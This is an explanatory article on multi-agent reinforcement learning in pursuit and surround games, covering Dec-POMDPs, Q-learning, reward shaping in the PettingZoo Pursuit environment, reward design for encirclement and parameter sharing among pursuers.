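# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in pursuit and surround games

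## Pursuit games and how teams are trained to play them

In a pursuit game, a team of pursuers tries to catch one or more evaders. In many versions no pursuer can catch an evader alone, so several have to close in together and block every way out. The game is a standard test problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs (agents) share an environment and learn by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour to the numerical rewards they receive. Researchers use it to study how a team comes to coordinate without a commander, and what goes wrong when it fails to. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward multi-target self-organizing pursuit in a partially observable Markov game*, list air combat, removing space debris and cleaning up pollution among the tasks with a similar structure.

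### The standard game

Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala introduced the game in *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (1986), a technical report for Boeing. Sun and colleagues describe the aim as finding the best communication structure for a group of agents. In the version researchers usually study, according to Stone and Veloso's *Multiagent Systems* (2000), four pursuers chase one evader on a grid of square cells. On each turn a player may step to a neighbouring cell, and no two players may share a cell. The evader moves at random and sometimes stays still, which makes it slightly slower than the pursuers. The pursuers win when the evader has no free cell to step into. This takes four pursuers in the open, one each to the north, south, east and west, but only three against the edge of a walled board and two in a corner.

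Small changes to the board can decide the game. On an endless plain, pursuers never catch an evader that runs due north at their own speed. But in some versions the board wraps around, so that a player who walks off the top comes back at the bottom, and a pursuer can head south to meet the evader. *Cooperative coevolution of real predator robots and virtual robots* (2019) uses this example to argue for walled boards, which resemble a room or a fenced park. Designers also choose whether players may move diagonally, whether they move at once or in turn, how far they see and whether they can send messages.

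Fixed rules work well in some versions of the pursuit game, so learning is not always needed. Stone and Veloso describe two early attempts. Stephens and Merx (1990) had each pursuer head for the nearest of the four cells around the evader. Two pursuers would often pick the same cell and get in each other's way, and the rule did poorly. Korf (1992) gave each pursuer an attraction to the evader and a repulsion from its teammates, which spread the team out so that it approached from different sides. This worked so well that Korf thought explicit cooperation was rarely necessary. Stone and Veloso remark that there would be no point in studying the game further if he were right in general, but Haynes and Sen (1998) found versions in which his rules fail. The amount of coordination needed therefore depends on the version of the game.

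### What counts as a capture

The choice of capture rule matters more than any other, and researchers use three rules. Under a touching rule, a pursuer only has to get next to the evader and tag it. Under an occupying rule, a pursuer has to land on the evader's cell or, where movement is continuous, come within a small distance of the evader. Under a surrounding rule, pursuers and walls must together block every side of the evader.

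Under a touching rule, one competent pursuer can catch a slow or random evader. Teammates help by cutting off escape routes, but they are not necessary. Occupying the evader's cell takes somewhat more precision because the pursuer has to anticipate the evader's next step, but one pursuer can still do it. To surround an evader in the open, four pursuers must occupy four different cells at once, without colliding, before the evader slips out. If each picked a side at random, all four would pick different sides only 24 times in 256, or about 9% of the time. Sun and colleagues judge surrounding the hardest of the three to coordinate. Their system caught nearly every evader with 2,048 pursuers, but they used reinforcement learning only to train the search for evaders and used a separate planning method for the surround.

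An agile evader can make teamwork valuable even when a single pursuer could in principle capture it. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuers that tried to capture the evader alone usually failed because it dodged them. The team learned to stagger its attempts, with one pursuer speeding ahead for a first try while two others approached more slowly, ready for a second.

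### The team's decision problem

To train a team, researchers first write the game as a formal decision problem. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, "partially observable" means that it may see only part of the situation, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken. The table lists the parts of the Dec-POMDP for a made-up game with four pursuers and an evader that moves at random on a walled 5×5 grid.

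| Part | Meaning | In the 5×5 game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Those who make decisions | The four pursuers |
| States | Every possible true situation | Every placing of five players on 25 cells: 6,375,600 |
| Actions | What each agent can do | North, south, east, west or stay: 5 each, 625 combinations for the team |
| Transitions | The chance of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | Pursuers move unless something blocks them; the evader stays put 10% of the time and otherwise steps at random |
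| Rewards | The number the team receives at each step | 1 when the evader has no way out, otherwise 0 |
| Observations | What each agent perceives, and with what probability | The contents of the 3×3 square around each pursuer, without errors |
| Horizon and discount | How long a game lasts, and how much later rewards count | At most 50 steps; discount 0.9 |

The evader is not listed as an agent because it moves at random and has no goal, which makes it part of the environment. If the evader learns to escape, it needs its own reward, and the problem becomes a game between opponents. Sun and colleagues give each pursuer a separate reward as well, arguing that even collaborators have to balance the group's benefit against their own.

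Narrow views make this problem very hard. A pursuer that saw the evader two steps ago and has since lost it should act on that memory, so its decision must depend on its whole history of observations and actions. Amato shows how fast the number of possible plans grows. If each pursuer could distinguish only ten observations and the game lasted three steps, each would have 111 observation histories to plan for and 5¹¹¹ possible plans (a number with 78 digits), and the team would have more than 10³¹⁰. In the worst case, finding the best plan takes time that grows doubly exponentially. If every pursuer saw the whole board, the time would grow only polynomially with the number of states and joint actions.

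### How a pursuer learns

Nobody searches all those plans. A learning agent starts with a poor policy and improves it. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into an action, and one can write it as

π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after history h.

In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. What the agent tries to increase is its return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the game:

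G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a capture reward of 1 that arrives after ten further steps adds about 0.35 to the return, and one that arrives after thirty adds about 0.04. The team therefore gets a higher return by catching the evader sooner, even without an explicit rule about speed.

An agent also has to try actions that look bad, since it may be wrong about them. A common recipe, ε-greedy exploration, is to choose

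the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and a random action with probability ε.

In a team of four pursuers with ε at 0.1, at least one moves at random on about a third of all steps. If a capture needs one particular move from each of the four at the same moment, a team moving at random will succeed on average once in 625 tries. Many designers therefore add small rewards for progress, such as touching an evader, to the reward for capture.

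Learning methods fall into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much return each action will bring and then pick the best. The best-known of them, Q-learning, keeps a value Q(h, a) for taking action a after history h, and corrects it after every step:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)]

The bracket subtracts the agent's previous estimate from the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action at the next history, h′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards that sum. Suppose a pursuer values a step towards the evader at 0.2, receives no reward for it, and reaches a position worth 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the discounted value of that position is 0.45, and if α is 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.225. Over many games, these updates spread the value of a capture backwards from the last step to the approach that made it possible.

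Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest one, REINFORCE, the agent plays a game through and then changes its weights ψ by

ψ ← ψ + αγᵗG ∇ log π(a | h)

The last term is the direction in weight-space that makes action a more likely, and G is the return after the agent took that action at step t. Actions that preceded a large return become more probable. Returns vary widely from game to game, so people usually subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the return the agent could expect anyway. Actor-critic methods combine the two families. The critic learns values, and the actor, which is the policy, learns from the critic's estimates.

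### Learning beside other learners

The easiest way to train four pursuers is to run one of these methods separately for each, treating the other three as part of the environment. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain that reinforcement learning typically assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same chance of leading to each outcome. This assumption fails when a pursuer's partners are also learning. Early in training, waiting on the evader's west side is nearly worthless because the other three wander about and never close the ring. Once they have learned to take their places, waiting there may be the best choice. The pursuer's earlier experience then misleads it, and when it changes its own behaviour, it makes the other three pursuers' estimates less accurate.

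This problem is called non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the responses to it by sophistication, from ignoring it, through forgetting old experience, to modelling how the other agents reason. Amato notes that independent Q-learning, which ignores the problem, can perform well, although it may never converge.

Even correct values would not be enough for the pursuers to coordinate. For example, two pursuers may have to fill the north and west sides of an evader, where either pursuer could take either side. Each pursuer values the two sides equally, since both have led to captures. If both go north, they collide and the evader escapes to the west. Amato makes the general point that when several joint plans are equally good, agents cannot tell from their individual values which plan the others are following.

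A central controller that moved all the pursuers would avoid this problem. But it needs fast and reliable communication throughout the game, and the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the size of the team, so eight pursuers with five moves each have 390,625 joint moves. The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including every pursuer's observations and actions and the true state of the board. Afterwards, each pursuer acts only on its own history. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) lists centralised training among the remedies for non-stationarity. It probably helps because a learning algorithm with access to all four pursuers' moves can trace a failed capture to the east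 pursuer's random step and avoid penalising the three that were in the right place.

There are several ways to do it. One is to give the whole team a single shared network. Another is to learn a value for the team and split it into parts, one for each agent. In the simplest version the team's value is just a sum:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + Q₃(h₃, a₃) + Q₄(h₄, a₄)

Each pursuer can then maximise its own part, and the parts will add up to the best total. QMIX, a popular refinement, allows any combination in which a rise in one agent's part never lowers the team's value. Amato points out that this should fail when an agent's best action depends on what others are doing at the same step, and the last move of a surround is such a case. Another approach trains a central critic on all the agents' information and uses it to improve separate actors.

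The benefit of central information is less clear than its popularity suggests. According to Amato, methods with a central critic are theoretically equivalent to their decentralised counterparts under mild assumptions, and in experiments they often perform about as well and sometimes worse. Sun and colleagues add that a central value function is tied to a fixed team size, so changing the number of pursuers may require retraining.

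### What the mathematics of pursuit can guarantee

Mathematicians studied pursuit games long before anyone trained agents to play them. Rufus Isaacs, who worked on missile guidance at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described pursuit with differential equations and looked for a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Such a pair determines the best result the pursuer can guarantee against any evader. Sun and colleagues observe that most of this work concerns two players with directly opposed interests.

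Results for larger teams depend heavily on their assumptions. *Cooperative Pursuit by Multiple Pursuers of a Single Evader* shows that, when the players are in general position, one, two or three pursuers make the capture, however large the team is. Its strategies are optimal in only some of the possible positions. Results also depend on whether movement is continuous or in discrete steps. Abram Besicovitch proved in 1952 that a man in a circular arena can evade an equally fast lion forever if both move continuously. For pursuers and evaders that move in discrete steps at equal speed, *Capture Pursuit Games on Unbounded Domains* (Alexander, Bishop and Ghrist, 2009) gives a condition that determines exactly when several pursuers will eventually capture an evader on a convex region, meaning one with no holes or inward bends.

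Researchers in another tradition model the chase on a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and ask how many pursuers are enough to guarantee a catch. This can be worked out for small graphs, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the graph grows. The board game Fox and Hounds shows how quickly the computation can grow. Under the rules in Math with Bad Drawings' *Fox and Hounds* (2026), four hounds that move only forwards try to leave a fox, which can also move back, with no move left. The programming project *Fox & Hounds* solved the game completely for several board sizes and found that, with perfect play, the hounds win on an 8×8 board and the fox wins on a 6×6 one. The 8×8 solution took three minutes and 650 megabytes of memory, and the 10×10 solution took eight hours and 41 gigabytes.

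In Fox and Hounds, each side sees everything, one player moves all the hounds, and the rules are fixed and known. Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible when pursuers instead see only a few cells each, cannot communicate, and face evaders whose behavior is unknown. Learning often still produces a good team under these conditions, but Amato knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy when agents have only partial views.

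Pursuit suits this kind of experiment because success is easy to measure by counting captures and the steps they took, and because a designer can adjust the difficulty by changing a single setting. A surrounding rule also makes teamwork necessary, since one skilled pursuer cannot earn a high score in the open alone. In the widely used grid world Pursuit, eight pursuers hunt thirty evaders on a 16×16 board. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) rewards its pursuers for fully surrounding an evader, while *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts an evader as caught once two pursuers have closed in on it. The second game is much easier, so a team's capture rate in it is weak evidence of how the team would do in the first.

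## The Pursuit grid world: what different rewards teach

Pursuit dates from 2017, when Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer used it in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test whether neural networks could learn teamwork by trial and error. The non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains the game as part of PettingZoo, a free software library. The rules are simple enough that one can work out on paper what each reward encourages.

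In the default setup described on the Farama Foundation's *Pursuit* page, eight pursuers and thirty evaders start at random positions on a 16×16 grid with an obstacle in the middle. The evaders move at random. Each pursuer has the usual five moves and sees the 7×7 square around itself as three layers of numbers marking the walls, the other pursuers and the evaders. A surrounded evader leaves the board, and the game ends when none remain or after 500 steps.

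| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Surrounding an evader | 5 to each pursuer in the ring |
| Touching an evader | 0.01 to the pursuer that touches it |
| Every step of the game | −0.1 |

Gupta and colleagues used the same rewards of 5 and 0.01 but did not mention a penalty for each step. Users can change all these numbers. They can also change one setting to replace the surrounding rule with an occupying rule, under which two pursuers on the evader's cell are enough to catch it.

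### Why touching pays

A reward for captures alone would be sparse. An untrained team moves more or less at random, so one can estimate its capture rate by imagining the players scattered over the board. The chance that pursuers occupy all four cells next to an evader in the open is about one in 2.5 million. Walls improve the odds to about one in 49,000 at an edge and one in 1,200 in a corner. With thirty evaders and 500 steps, this gives very roughly one capture every four games, with nearly three-quarters of captures in corners. The team would therefore have few captures to learn from, and most would be examples of cornering rather than a four-sided surround.

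Touches are far more common. At the start of the game, a pursuer on a random cell has an evader next to it about a third of the time. Gupta and colleagues write that they needed the touch reward "to ease exploration", and they added a reward of the same size to Waterworld, a similar game with continuous movement. The touch reward encourages pursuers to approach evaders and stay near them, and several pursuers already crowded around the same evader are much more likely to surround it by accident. Gupta and colleagues do not report a run without the touch reward, so it is unclear how much it helped.

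It does not seem to have distracted the pursuers from the real task. When more than four pursuers met, the trained team split into groups of four, the number needed for a surround, and the pursuers consistently tried to herd evaders together.

### Touching against catching

There was still some reason to worry, because a pursuer can collect the touch reward again and again. Five hundred touches add up to one capture, and a game lasts 500 steps. With the discount of 0.99 that Gupta and colleagues used, a pursuer that touched an evader on every step forever would have a return of

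0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99² + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0

A guaranteed capture n steps away is worth 5 × 0.99ⁿ now, which is more than 1.0 for n up to 160. Crossing the board from one corner to the opposite corner takes 30 steps, so a capture that the team knows how to make will almost always be worth more than 1.0.

The calculation undervalues capture because it assumes that a pursuer earns no touch rewards beforehand. If the pursuer can stand beside the evader while its partners arrive, it collects both rewards, and its return is 1 + 4 × 0.99ⁿ. This is higher than the return from touching forever, however long the partners take.

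| Steps until the capture | Capture only | Touching until the capture | Touching forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.52 | 4.62 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3.03 | 3.42 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| 160 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

The risk that a capture will fail, however, gives a pursuer more reason to stay beside an evader it is already touching. Suppose it has to leave that evader to help with a capture ten steps away, and gets nothing if the attempt fails. The attempt is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 22% of the time. A trained team can manage that, but a half-trained one may not. I expect any harm from the touch reward to appear at that stage, with pursuers settling for touching evaders before they have learned to surround them.

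The sum also covers only one pursuer. A capture in the open gives each of four pursuers a reward of 5, while a touch rewards only the pursuer that makes it. If the team pools its rewards, one capture is worth 2,000 touches.

The penalty per step is ten times the touch reward, but it matters less than its size suggests. A pursuer receives it whether it touches, catches or wanders, so the penalty affects its choice of action only when that choice changes the length of the game. The game ends early only when the last evader has gone. Finishing at step 200 instead of step 500 avoids 30 points of penalty, as much as the reward for six captures, but at a discount of 0.99 this saving is worth only about 1.3 at the start of the game. The saving becomes important when the last capture is near. With one evader left and 300 steps to go, capturing it earns 5 and avoids about 9.5 in discounted penalties,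 whereas touching it for the rest of the game would earn less than 1.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Gupta and colleagues describe reward shaping as modifying rewards to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. Not every extra reward has this property, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two examples of shaping that goes wrong. A learner on a bicycle that is rewarded for balancing as well as for reaching its destination may ride in circles, because turning towards the destination is risky. A soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring may earn more from touches than from goals.

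In both examples the learner profits from a loop that brings it no closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′ the learner then receives an extra

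F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 1 when a pursuer is next to an evader and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. A pursuer that steps up to an evader gains 0.99. It loses 0.01 on every step it stays there and 1 when it leaves. If it steps in and straight out again, the total after discounting is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the loop earns nothing. The same cancellation happens over a whole game:

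F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first shaping reward contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once discounted, contains −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only a term that depends on the starting state, which the learner cannot influence. (In a game that ends, this requires a final potential of zero.) Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

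The touch reward in Pursuit cannot be written in this form for any choice of potential. A pursuer that stays beside an evader receives 0.01 on every step, so the potential for touching must satisfy 0.99Φ − Φ = 0.01, which gives Φ = −1. A pursuer that stays away from evaders receives nothing, so the potential for being away must be 0. The formula then gives 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99 for the step from away to touching, but the game gives +0.01.

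The touch reward is therefore not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. According to slides from Brown University, the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient for that, but it is necessary only if the guarantee must hold in every environment. A reward of another form can be harmless in a particular environment, and the arithmetic above suggests that a touch reward of 0.01 beside a capture reward of 5 is usually harmless in this game.

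Adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing a Q-learner's initial estimates, which experience can then correct. Wiewiora proved this for a single Q-learner, and Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the proof to several in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Suppose one Q-learner receives the shaping reward, and another does not but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. Their estimates in a given state therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions, so the two learners rank the actions identically and behave identically.

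With several learners, the guarantee becomes weaker. One pursuer's best policy depends on what its partners do, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko prove instead that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, though, some much worse than others. Shaping changes how the agents explore and therefore which equilibrium they reach, as Devlin and Kudenko also found in experiments. They cite two earlier applications where a good potential made the agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium.

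Suppose that in Pursuit only captures are rewarded and every evader is in the open. If all the other pursuers sit still, the last one gains nothing by moving, so idling is an equilibrium. Potential-based shaping may help the team learn to stop idling, but idling remains an equilibrium. The touch reward removes it, because each pursuer then gains by approaching an evader whatever its partners do. It may create another poor equilibrium, in which every pursuer stays beside its own evader and none can gain by leaving to start surrounding another. Even so, a reward without the guarantee of potential-based shaping could be more useful to a team than one with it.

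### Paying the team or the pursuers in the ring

Gupta and colleagues also compared two ways of distributing the same rewards. A global reward goes to every pursuer for every capture, while a local reward goes only to the pursuers involved. Local rewards consistently improved convergence during training in Pursuit and the two other games tested. The researchers show this with learning curves but give no figures for the size of the gap. They still scored results on the global reward, so counting rewards differently does not explain the advantage.

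The likely reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out whose actions led to a reward. When four of the eight pursuers surround an evader in the open, a global reward also goes to the four elsewhere on the board, and the learning algorithm makes their moves more likely too. These errors average out over many games, but the team needs more experience to learn, and the problem grows with the size of the team. In a team of forty, thirty-six pursuers would receive a reward for a capture in which they had no part.

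Local rewards give nothing to a pursuer that drives an evader towards its partners but doesn't join the ring itself. This weakness probably matters little in a surround game, because every pursuer that is essential at the end stands next to the evader and receives the reward of 5. It would matter much more in a game where one pursuer can make the capture alone while others cut off the escape routes.

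The current version of Pursuit shares rewards among all pursuers by default, which is closer to the arrangement that trained less well in 2017. Version 4 of the Farama Foundation's code already had the current capture, touch and step values, but it changed how pursuers share rewards. Scores on Pursuit are therefore hard to compare unless researchers report the version and the sharing setting.

### A capture checked too late

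The order of events within a step also matters. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the original code the pursuers moved first, then the evaders moved at random, and then the program checked for captures and assigned rewards. An evader that the pursuers had just surrounded could therefore escape before the check. This makes the reward noisy for a learner, because the same move can earn 5 one time and nothing the next.

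The fix was to swap two lines of code so that the check came before the evaders' move. Terry and colleagues tested the change with Ape-X DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, which had performed best on this game. They trained it four times with the change and four times without it. The changed version did better every time and earned 22.03% more reward on average. With PPO, a common policy-gradient method, the gain was 16.12%.

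Terry and colleagues attribute the gain to removing a random part of the reward that the pursuers could not control. This is plausible, but part of the gain may come from the new order making the game easier. Every closed ring now counts, so a team that played exactly as before would score more. Separating the two effects would require training teams under each order and then scoring them all under the same one. Terry and colleagues regard the old order not as a bug but as a way of making the game harder that is representative of real problems. The old order may even be the better test for someone who cares about real evaders, because those do not wait for a check.

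They blame the oversight on the usual way of programming such games. In most multi-agent software, all agents act at once, and each receives a single number that sums its rewards from every source. In PettingZoo, agents act one at a time, so each reward is tied to a particular move. Taking turns also helps when two agents try to enter the same cell. When all agents act at once, the program has to decide who gets the cell, and if the first agent on the list always wins, the second has chosen its action from an outdated observation.

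### When a touched evader stays in play

In Pursuit, a capture removes the evader, so the pursuers have to find another. In the pursuit game in MAgent, a platform that can run up to a million agents on one server, evaders stay on the board after they are attacked (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017). The game rewards pursuers for attacking evaders and penalises the evaders they attack. The trained pursuers learned to close in with nearby teammates and lock evaders into pens, where they could collect a reward on every step.

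The Farama Foundation also maintains a version of this game. According to its *Adversarial Pursuit* page, 25 pursuers face 50 smaller and much faster evaders on a 45×45 map. A pursuer earns 1 for tagging an evader but loses 0.2 for every attempt, so a successful tag earns a net 0.8. Attempting a tag is worthwhile if it succeeds more than one time in five. A slow pursuer may not manage that against a fast evader in the open, but it can succeed on every step against an evader in a pen, earning 80 over 100 steps.

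One could call this specification gaming, which means earning the stated reward in a way the designer did not intend. The name "Pursuit" suggests a chase that ends in a catch, but these pursuers pen in one evader and tag it repeatedly. This would disappoint someone who wanted them to tag as many different evaders as possible. The reward also has the same flaw as the soccer example, since agents can earn it without limit through repeated contact.

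I think trapping the evaders is better described as the intended solution. Zheng and colleagues present the pens as a demonstration of local cooperation and name no other goal that the pursuers neglected. The Farama Foundation writes in its instructions that pursuers must work together to trap evaders "so they can be tagged continually". Those instructions came after people had seen the behaviour, so they are weaker evidence of what the designers first intended. But Terry and colleagues could have corrected the reward when they brought MAgent's games into PettingZoo. They slightly changed the rewards in *Gather* and *Tiger-Deer* so that emergent behaviour would not follow directly from the reward structure, and they list no such change for the pursuit game.

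The same behaviour would be a failure in the game of Gupta and colleagues, where the goal is to clear the board. Three pursuers could hold an evader there, leave the fourth side open, and touch it until time ran out. Each would earn 0.01 per step but give up a reward of 5, so these rewards discourage it. With a touch reward above 0.05, endless touching would be worth more than an immediate capture if no other evaders remained. A designer who wants captures can avoid the problem by removing caught evaders, rewarding only the first tag of each evader, or making the touch reward potential-based.

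### A reward for encirclement

On a walled board, pursuers may also learn to capture in a way the designer does not want. Wu, Sofge and Lofaro (2022), in *Crafting a Robotic Swarm Pursuit-Evasion Capture Strategy Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from earlier work in which a team often captured evaders against the sides or in the corners of a square arena, a strategy of little use in a space without walls. They wanted three pursuers to surround a faster evader without help from the walls, so they designed a reward based on the team's shape.

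Their game takes place in a circular arena with a radius of 70 metres. Everyone moves at constant speed and controls only how sharply to turn. A single pursuer makes the capture by colliding with the evader, so the rules do not require a surround, and it is up to the reward to encourage one. The three pursuers form the corners of a triangle. Wu and colleagues draw the largest circle that fits inside this triangle, its inscribed circle, and treat it as the area under the team's control. At each step they calculate three quantities for every pursuer:

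P = w × (distance from the evader to the circle's centre) / (largest possible distance in the arena)

E = |d − d̄| / (d̄ × (N − 1))

C = 1 − d / d(max)

Here d is the pursuer's own distance to the centre of the circle, d̄ is the average for all N pursuers, d(max) is the largest value d can take, and w is a weight. P is small when the evader is near the centre. E is zero for every pursuer only when all three are equally far from the centre, which happens only if the triangle has equal sides. C rises towards 1 as the pursuer closes in. The reward is then

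R = −P − E − c, if the evader is outside the circle

R = −P − E − c + α × C × eᶜ, if it is inside (the exponent is C)

The constant c keeps the basic reward negative, and α sets how aggressive the pursuers are. A capture adds 100.

The two cases produce a hunt in two stages. While the evader is outside the circle, a pursuer gains nothing by closing in, so the team spreads out until the circle contains the evader. The last term then rewards the team for tightening the ring. This term grows faster as the ring shrinks. Moving C from 0 to 0.5 adds about 0.8α, and moving it from 0.5 to 1 adds about 1.9α. Without this increase, pursuers might hold a safe, wide ring for the whole game. If the evader breaks out, the term disappears and the team has to spread out again.

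This reward is not potential-based either, because the pursuers receive it on every step that they are in a good formation. In principle, they could get more reward by keeping the evader inside the circle and never catching it. With Wu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, receiving x per step forever would give a discounted total of 100x, so an immediate capture worth 100 is better as long as x is below 1.

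They compared their method with a standard one from the earlier work, and ran 500 test games for each speed of evader.

| Evader's speed and turning rate | Captures, encircling | Captures, standard | Average time, encircling | Average time, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as pursuers | 100% | 100% | 22 s | 13 s |
| 10% higher | 100% | 99.2% | 35 s | 30 s |
| 25% higher | 93.2% | 79.8% | 78 s | 59 s |

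The encircling team caught the fastest evader more often, but took longer at every evader speed. The times cover only games that ended in a capture, so part of the gap in the last row may come from difficult captures that only the encircling team completed. That cannot explain the gap in the first row, where both teams caught every evader and the encircling team took 9 seconds longer. Forming a ring takes time, and a team doesn't need one to catch an evader with no speed advantage.

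It is harder to say how much of this the reward achieved, because the two methods also gave their pursuers different observations. The encircling pursuers received the position of the circle's centre as an input. The reward also did not stop the pursuers from using the wall, which they did consistently in early tests, even in a circular arena without corners. Wu and colleagues then reprogrammed the evader, which followed a fixed rule, to treat the whole boundary as if pursuers were standing along it. After that, the evader kept away from the edge, and they observed captures only in open space. The final behaviour therefore depends on the arena and the evader's avoidance of walls as well as on the reward. If an evader ran to the edge, the pursuers might still pin it there. Wu and colleagues also put the trained policies on small robots with tank treads and saw the same ring begin to form,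 but they could not complete full-scale trials.

### Asking people which hunt looked better

All these designers had to write a formula for how good a hunt was. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements instead. Dai, Wang and colleagues argue that a single number is a poor measure of coordination when agents have to balance several goals, such as speed, smooth movement and cooperation between neighbours.

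In Dai and colleagues' method, each agent adds a little random noise to the weights of its policy. The team plays a short stretch with the original policies and another with the altered ones. For each agent, a person compares the two stretches, looking only at that agent and its near neighbours, and picks the better one. The agent uses this choice to estimate how to adjust its weights, roughly by moving them towards the noise if the person preferred the altered version and away from it otherwise. No agent needs an explicit reward or a central controller. Dai and colleagues report that the method was effective in simulations of a grid world and a predator-prey game.

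They also prove that learning converges, but only to a point where small changes to the policies bring almost no improvement. Such a point can still be a poor team policy, like the equilibrium in which every pursuer keeps to its own evader. The short comparisons could also cause problems in a pursuit game, because someone who watches pursuers hold an evader in a tight pen for twenty steps may well prefer that to a messier stretch that leads to a capture on the thirtieth step.

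## One shared policy for all pursuers

Researchers can train eight pursuers with a separate policy for each or one policy shared by all. With a shared policy, each pursuer learns from the experience of all the others. This is called parameter sharing when the policy is a neural network. But pursuers must do different things at the same time to surround a target, and it is not obvious how one policy could send four of them to four different sides.

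### Pursuers that pooled what they learned

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several kinds of sharing among pursuers that hunted randomly moving evaders on a small grid. Each pursuer used tabular Q-learning and perceived only the relative position of the nearest evader, if one was close enough to see. In most experiments, a pursuer could catch an evader alone by landing on its cell.

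Two pursuers that used and updated the same table learned much faster than two with separate tables, because the table received two updates per step instead of one. Tan also tried looser arrangements. In one, the pursuers kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In another, a pursuer that made a catch sent its partner a record of the whole chase, and the partner updated its own table as if it had made the catch itself. All of these sped up learning, and none was clearly better than the others. Pursuers that learned without sharing took longer to train but eventually caught evaders just as quickly.

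Pursuers with a wide view caught evaders in fewer steps when they told each other where they saw one, but sharing this information hindered training when their view was narrow. Tan's explanation is that a short-sighted pursuer could not stay with an evader long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

In the last set of experiments, two pursuers had to be on the evader's cell or next to it to capture it. Pursuers that perceived only evaders headed straight for one, and when they chose different ones, neither made a catch. Tan then added the partner's relative position to what each pursuer perceived. These pursuers learned more slowly at first but ended up catching evaders in fewer steps. They did so even with a single evader on the grid, when they could not choose different targets.

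The slow start comes from the number of situations a pursuer has to tell apart. A pursuer that sees three cells in every direction can see the evader in any of 49 cells or not at all, which makes 50 situations. Tracking one partner as well raises the number to 2,500, and tracking three raises it to 6,250,000. A table needs a separate estimate for every action in every situation. A neural network can treat similar situations alike, which makes it practical to give each pursuer much more information about its partners.

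### One network trained on everyone's experience

Gupta and colleagues trained their shared network with a method they call PS-TRPO. It adds parameter sharing to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method for a single agent, and repeats three steps:

1. All the pursuers play with the current network, and the algorithm records what each one observed, did and received.
2. For every action, the algorithm calculates the advantage A, which is the return that followed minus the return that a simple baseline predicted.
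3. The algorithm changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far the policy may move.

In the third step, the algorithm looks for the weights that maximise the average, over the experience of all the pursuers, of

[π_new(a | o, m) / π_old(a | o, m)] × A(o, m, a)

Here o is a pursuer's observation, a is its action and m is its number in the team. Suppose a pursuer took a step north that had a probability of 0.2, and its return was 1 higher than the baseline predicted. Raising the probability to 0.25 makes the ratio 1.25, so the step adds 1.25 to the sum instead of 1. If the return had been 1 lower than predicted, the same change would add −1.25 instead of −1, so lowering the probability would increase the sum.

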